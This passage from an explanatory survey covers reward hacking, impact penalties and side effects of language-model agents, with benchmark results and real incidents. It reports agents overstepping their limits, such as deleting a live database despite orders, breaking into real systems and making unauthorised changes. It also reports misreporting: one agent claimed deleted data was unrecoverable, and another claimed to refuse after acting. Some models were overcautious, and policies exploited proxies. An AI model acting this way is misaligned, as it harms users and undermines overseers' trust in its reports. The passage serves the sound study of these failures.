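The derivation also assumes that the proxy omits only costs. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers hidden benefits as well. Suppose half of the administrators' actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and half have a hidden cost of 10. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the costly half. With q = 0.01, a hidden benefit of 10 on 99% of actions could conceal a hidden loss of 990 on the other 1%. If hidden benefits are unlimited, the bound gives no protection,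 and only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three and did worse than quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey's agents had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

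### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models use a softer limit. They begin with a *reference policy*, usually a model trained to predict or imitate human text, and then train it further with rewards. To keep the new policy close to the reference, they subtract a penalty based on relative entropy, which in this field usually goes by the name *KL divergence*. In its simplest form, the objective is

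average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference and β is the penalty weight. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes out the version for a sequence of actions, where the penalty adds up log π − log π_ref at each step. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the reward for action a. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. Suppose the reference archives the folder in 90% of jobs, deletes it in almost all the others, and wipes the disk once in 100,000 jobs. With rewards of 8, 10 and 50, the new policy wipes the disk 0.07% of the time if β = 10, about 4% if β = 5 and over 99.9% if β = 2.

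This difference remains if we limit the total divergence instead of choosing β. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). It wipes the disk at most 0.1% of the time, while another policy with the same divergence could wipe it 46% of the time.

Even so, KL divergence has an advantage over some other measures, because it is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes an action the reference never takes. A 1% limit on *total variation distance*, which measures how much probability has moved, would let the agent wipe the disk 1% of the time even if the reference never did.

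### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

This advantage depends on the reference being the trusted policy. In practice, the reference is a model that has learned to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a disk's owner would never wipe it, but the imitator is uncertain and gives wiping a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always wipes the disk then has an infinite divergence from the owner, but a divergence of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

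Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every computable explanation of what people have done so far, and more to simpler ones. Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every explanation of people's behaviour, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that people will do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. If E and the reward are both simple to describe, the second explanation is only slightly more complicated, so the imitator keeps giving it some weight. Once E happens, the agent can therefore maximise its reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator.

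In Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem for pessimistic agents, the possibility that everything changes after E makes an agent hold back, whereas here the same kind of possibility allows the agent to act.

The agent needs a divergence of at most about the combined length of short programs describing the reward, the event and the target score, plus a constant. More training data helps only by using up the simplest new events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

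No real language model is an ideal imitator, so they also ran an experiment. The base version of Mixtral, a language model released in 2023, played a student in a conversation. A second copy, with a small network trained on top of it, played the teacher and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, depending on how positive the reply sounded. The teacher could diverge from the original model by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

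With 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came when the teacher first fell silent. After that, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably.

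| Comparison | Share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 judged the less optimised teacher better |
|---|---|
| Original model against 10 nats | 84.7% |
| Original model against 20 nats | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% |

An agent needs a divergence of roughly 10 nats to consistently do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They also found that, under the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, even though their average divergence per word was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence.

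The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its reference does not rule out. It doesn't test the prediction about new events, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak for that. They also discarded one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible model of the disk's owner gives wiping the disk a probability of 0, the imitator does too. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with whatever probability remains. As long as the set includes the correct model, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person. Nobody yet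 knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may prevent it from achieving the best superhuman results.

### Penalising differences in the states reached

Small differences in each action can also add up to a large difference in results. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a controller that gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. Its proxy objective puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the controller learns to give slightly less than the reference policy each time. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

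They therefore compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. They call a proxy *correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations the reference policy reaches. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its own corrected proxy can't be hacked in this sense.

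Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each situation. It is the new policy's frequency divided by the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. If r = 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 on the proxy with χ² = 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With the same proxy gain and χ² = 4, the lower limit is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen.

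Quantilizers illustrate how much optimisation this allows. A quantilizer making a single choice from the top fraction q has χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is as high as 0.8. Choosing from the top half then gains 0.80 on the proxy and guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth gains 1.75 on the proxy, but the subtracted term is 1.8, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

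Chi-squared divergence also penalises rare events much more heavily than KL divergence does. The policy that wiped the disk 46% of the time has the same KL divergence as the quantilizer with q = 0.01, but its χ² is about 21,000, compared with 99 for the quantilizer.

States are harder to compare than actions because no formula gives the occupancy measure of a neural network's policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to identify which of the two policies produced given states and actions, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They tested the method in versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar simulations and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

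| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

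Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did much worse than the reference policy in every case. Penalising actions prevented most of this damage but brought little or no improvement in the epidemic and blood-sugar tests. Penalising states and actions together closed about 85% of the gap between the reference and training on the true reward in the traffic and blood-sugar tests, but only 11% in the epidemic test. Penalising states alone was less reliable, and in traffic it scored −2.18 with χ², barely better than the reference.

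These results use the best weight for each kind of penalty, and finding that weight required the true reward. The theorem suggests a weight for the χ² penalty, but that weight depends on the correlation r, which a designer can only estimate. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

They also trained a chatbot on a learned reward and used a larger reward model's score in place of the true reward. That score fell from 16.37 to 9.16 without a penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Penalising states made no difference, because a chatbot that writes a single reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next. An agent that uses tools over many steps does affect what it encounters later, so a penalty on its actions alone may miss the kind of gradual drift that harmed the simulated patient.

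## Side effects of language-model agents

A language-model agent can answer emails, edit files and change database records on someone's behalf. Relative reachability would be hard to calculate for such an agent because nobody can list all the states an inbox might be in. Researchers who test these agents usually use a simpler method, which is to list the changes the user authorised and count any others the agent makes.

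### Counting unauthorised changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* uses this method in SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks. Each task comes with a mailbox, a calendar, a set of support tickets and a list of the changes that the request permits. After a run, a program extracts every change the agent made and removes the permitted ones:

unauthorised changes = changes made − (changes the user authorised + routine bookkeeping)

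The only bookkeeping it allows is marking an email as read when the agent has also answered, moved or otherwise dealt with it. The program separately replays the changes to check whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and another tool contains an open ticket about the same complaint. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and commented on the ticket. They achieved the goal, but the comment counts as an unauthorised change.

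The list of authorised changes serves the same purpose as the baseline in an impact penalty, without requiring a simulation of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. However, someone has to write the list for every task, which is practical in a test but much less so for an agent that receives requests nobody has prepared for.

SABENCH's overall rate of 15.2% comes from 2,211 runs, one for each model on each task. The rate depends heavily on what makes the task risky:

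| Source of risk | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | two emails fit the user's description | 38.8% |
| Opportunity to do extra work | a ticket is linked to the email | 11.0% |
| Look-alike target | a similar email has come from someone else | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | moving a meeting could send notices to outside partners | 6.5% |

The rate on ambiguous requests is high even though every model was instructed to ask a short question instead of guessing. Rates were also about twice as high for targets that belonged to a series or thread, or had related items in several tools, as for targets that stood alone.

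Among runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Much of this comes from how the program scores ambiguous tasks. In these tasks the agent should ask a question, so there are no goal conditions, and the program counts the goal as achieved whatever the agent does. On the 156 clear tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Task success was a poor predictor of this rate. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of them and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rate was partly due to excessive caution. It changed nothing and ended with a question on 17.3% of the clear tasks, more than any other model.

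SABENCH counts unauthorised changes, whether or not they cause harm. If a user tells the disk-space agent to delete a folder, SABENCH would record no side effect, even if the folder held the only copy of the files. An unauthorised but well-meant comment on a ticket counts as much as cancelling a series of meetings. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace can see lowers the overall rate to 7.6%.

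People can also disagree about what a request authorises. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and agreed with the program on 72 of those. They answered "unsure" in almost a quarter of their individual ratings.

### Going beyond the request

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead lists what the agent must not do. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task names specific forbidden actions, so the test misses any other overstep. The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools.

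Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents took forbidden actions about as often when the actions were harmful as when they were harmless. In 91 pairs of tasks, the forbidden action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy in one version but not in the other. Agents took the harmful action in 17.9% of runs and the harmless one in 20.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. An agent with a working impact penalty should show a much larger gap. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of the job (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6%).

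Agents rarely need to exceed their authorization to finish a task. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases, each with a permitted route and a tempting forbidden shortcut. For 86% of the tasks, they observed at least one run that succeeded and stayed within the permitted limits.

Some violations appear when the agent's objective leaves out a rule. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave eight models jobs such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. When the agent had only a performance target and nobody asked it to break a rule, between 10.1% and 29.5% of its actions still broke one, depending on the model. The most striking violations were of a limit on investment size, which two models broke in 92% and 94% of their actions when given only a return target. None of the eight broke it when the user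 openly asked them to. The models seem to have been able to recognise that breaking the limit was wrong, but they didn't act on this when the breach was only a way to meet the target.

### Knowing when to hold back

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one the agent should do the job, and in the other it should refuse or ask a question, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

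The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models were correct 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. They were no more likely to hold back correctly on tasks that involved a change (58.5%) than on tasks that required only a report (61.8%).

The order of steps caused some of the worst failures. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then reported that it had refused. On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, a tool had already returned the warning sign in 74% of the failures.

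Models do better at judging a proposed action than at investigating and acting themselves. In *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), models asked whether to allow, block or postpone a proposed action chose correctly between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time. When they had to investigate and take one action themselves, they succeeded between 31.3% and 61.1% of the time. The second test was stricter because an agent had to establish every relevant fact before acting. For example, an agent failed if it refunded the right charge without checking that the charge was a duplicate. The gap still gives some support to having a separate model review each action before the agent takes it.

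### Laboratories' own tests

AI companies run similar tests before they release a model. OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never did. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in simulated browsing and office work.

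A model with a result of 0% could still fail sometimes. If it passes 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI had also designed the test in response to an earlier incident, and a model that avoids a known kind of failure can still be prone to a new one. A note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

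Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that Mythos 5 was aware these actions were transgressive while taking them. If this is right, the model gave the harm too little weight rather than overlooking it. Warning the model that an action is destructive might then not change its behavior, just as a warning about missing backups didn't help an agent whose objective counted only gigabytes.

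### Incidents outside the laboratory

Ars Technica described two cases of lost data in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (2025). In one, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than a thousand executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It then claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin restored it.

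In the other case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it tried to move then overwrote the previous one. An impact penalty calculated from the agent's own beliefs would probably not have prevented this loss, because the agent believed it was only moving files, which changes very little.

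A wrong belief about the surroundings also contributed to several incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests whose instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In four incidents, they broke into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

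The models had evidence that the systems might be real, so this was not unawareness in the strict sense. They needed to give that possibility enough weight. With the numbers from the disk-space example, an agent should stop once it thinks the chance that the system is real is above 10%. Worst-case planning would stop it earlier, if its list of plausible cases includes "this is real". In a later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

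Reported incidents show that a failure can happen in real use, and often how it happens, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many jobs went well or how many failures went unreported. Ten known deletions would be a rate of one in a thousand if agents had run ten thousand jobs, but one in a hundred million if they had run a billion. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that their 44 cases may reflect which failures people document and share.

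Benchmarks do count every run, but their designers choose tasks where mistakes are likely. The 19.2% and 15.2% figures therefore do not estimate how often an agent oversteps in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing models, or the same model with and without a safeguard.

### Asking first and previewing changes

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two instructions on 115 of its tasks, including all the ambiguous ones. One was for the agent to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing an item the user had not named. The other was for it to list every intended change before starting.

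| Model | Instruction | Runs with an unauthorised change | Goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | none | 18.3% | 95.7% |
| | ask first | 5.2% | 79.1% |
| | list changes | 13.0% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | none | 25.2% | 93.9% |
| | ask first | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| | list changes | 20.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | none | 24.3% | 97.4% |
| | ask first | 7.0% | 84.3% |
| | list changes | 13.0% | 95.7% |

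Asking first prevented more than half of the unauthorised changes but also stopped the agent from finishing some tasks. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the rate of unauthorised changes by 13.1 percentage points and the success rate by 16.6 points, which is worthwhile if an unauthorised change is at least 1.3 times as bad as an unfinished task. This threshold is about 1.1 for Kimi and 0.8 for Qwen. The loss of success may be smaller in practice, because a real user could answer the question and let the agent carry on, though this would take some of the user's time. Listing the changes reduced success less, but only Qwen's improvement was clearly more than chance.

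In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a simulated user answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. The agents chose whether to ask, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks that prompt questions. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent asked. But agents asked in only 31.8% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3%.

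The position of a reminder can matter as much as its content. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with a side effect that SABENCH would miss, because the agent causes it by reading. In small fictional worlds, an agent can travel back in time and change something, but whatever it has already read about must stay true. If it looks at a photograph of an object left behind in a hall, it can no longer go back and load the object onto a van.

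Claude Sonnet 5.5 read such a record in 56% of the runs where it should have left it alone, and its success rate was 67%, compared with 91% for perfect play. Adding a general sentence to the rules, saying that reading can make some changes impossible, prevented about half of these mistakes. Putting the same warning under every record reduced them to 1%, even though the model still had to work out which records were dangerous. This also reduced the mistakes to 3% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6% for GPT-6 Luna, but no reminder helped the older GPT-4o-mini. The time-travel setting is artificial, but opening an email that sends a read receipt is also an irreversible read.

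### Penalties and feedback

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried a penalty on language-model agents. In their experiments, two agents have separate tasks in a shared codebase. Each can edit only its own files, and a reviewer has to handle any change to the other agent's files. When the reviewer becomes unavailable, an agent often edits its own files to make a change the other agent needs, which the researchers call a *favour*. In *trap tasks*, the obvious version of this change breaks a service that belongs to an absent third team, but a safe version exists.

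Although nobody rewarded or instructed the agents to help each other, they did each other favours in 58.8% of the series of tasks across four models. In trap tasks, 43.7% of the favours harmed the absent team. This rate also differed widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the safe version and did harm in at most 1.4% of such favours.

Choudhury and colleagues then tested remedies on GPT-6 Luna, using 200 trap tasks for each. One remedy penalised favours that harmed the absent team. Two others reported failures in that team's software tests, one with a list of recently edited files and the other with the exact edit that had caused the failure. The third column of the table shows the share of all tasks that ended in harm, which is the product of the first two columns.

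| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Tasks with harm | Requesting agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 77.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 70.5% |
| Failures and edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 83.0% |
| Failures and their exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the harm, partly by making agents less willing to help. Telling the agents the exact cause of the harm kept harm per task about as low, and the requesting agent succeeded 13 percentage points more often than with the penalty. With that information, the agents could choose a safer way to help instead of helping less.

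Both remedies need tests that detect the harm, so neither covers damage that nobody has thought to test for. AUP's penalty was meant to cover such damage. Feedback also arrives after the harm is done, which is acceptable only if the damage can be repaired. These results come from a single model.

Rules about what agents could edit stopped more favours than rules about whom they could ask. In a separate test with a mixture of tasks, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer. The share of tasks with a favour fell only from 86% to 61%, because owners could still see the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The favours that remained were as harmful as before. Telling agents to edit only the files that their own task required ended all favours, including safe ones, and nearly every requesting agent needed a safe favour to finish its task.

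### Tools labelled by their effects

An agent could avoid some side effects if it knew the effects of each of its tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives every tool one of four labels. A *pure* tool only calculates, a *read* tool looks something up, a *write* tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a *destructive* tool makes a change that nobody can undo. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients may read it before anyone tries to take it back.

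A program uses the labels to check three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive action, must read an item before changing it, and must not repeat an action if doing so would duplicate its effect, such as creating a calendar event. The researchers trained small models on examples that followed these rules in a simulated office. Before training, Qwen3-4B took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. After training on the first set of examples, it took none, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

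They then gave the model a set of online-shopping tools it had never seen. Its destructive actions there were buying, cancelling orders and requesting refunds.

| Training | Shopping tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive actions in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 |
| Office examples | 82.6% | 24 |
| Office examples with labels visible and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 |
| Office examples plus practice at declining unsuitable tools | 73.9% | 64 |
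| Office examples, then training on pairs of good and bad actions | 67.1% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but less careful. The researchers think it had learned to ask before using particular tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible. In the basic version of the training, only the checking program had access to the labels. Showing them to the model helped a little, though the improvement could be due to chance. Training on pairs of good and bad actions brought the count below that of the untrained model, but caused many tasks to fail.

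As with SafeLife's training boards, results on familiar cases can be misleading. A developer who tested this model only on office tools would wrongly conclude that it had stopped taking destructive actions without permission. The labels are still useful outside the model, because a program can use them to block any unconfirmed destructive call, whatever the tool's name. This works only if somebody has labelled the tool correctly.

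### Recovering from a fault

Even an agent that follows its instructions can cause damage when a tool fails halfway through a job. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied *lost acknowledgements*, in which a remote system completes an action but the confirmation never arrives. An agent renewing a subscription then sees an error, concludes that the payment failed and pays again. The agent acts on a false belief about what its last command did, as Gemini CLI did with the folder it had not created.

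Sah and colleagues ran each job with and without the fault, to separate the ability to do the job from the ability to recover. Their main study used 12 kinds of job and two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The agents succeeded 83.5% of the time without the fault, and 46.7% of the time when it occurred in jobs they could otherwise do. In 53.3% of their runs, agents that simply tried again repeated an action that had already taken effect.

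One remedy is an *idempotency key*, a code attached to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. Agents recovered every time on the three jobs whose systems supported such keys. Many of the systems ignored the keys, so over all 12 jobs the recovery rate rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Where a key works, it makes a repeated payment request harmless, whatever the agent believes about the first. It doesn't help with a wrong deletion, which takes effect on the first request.
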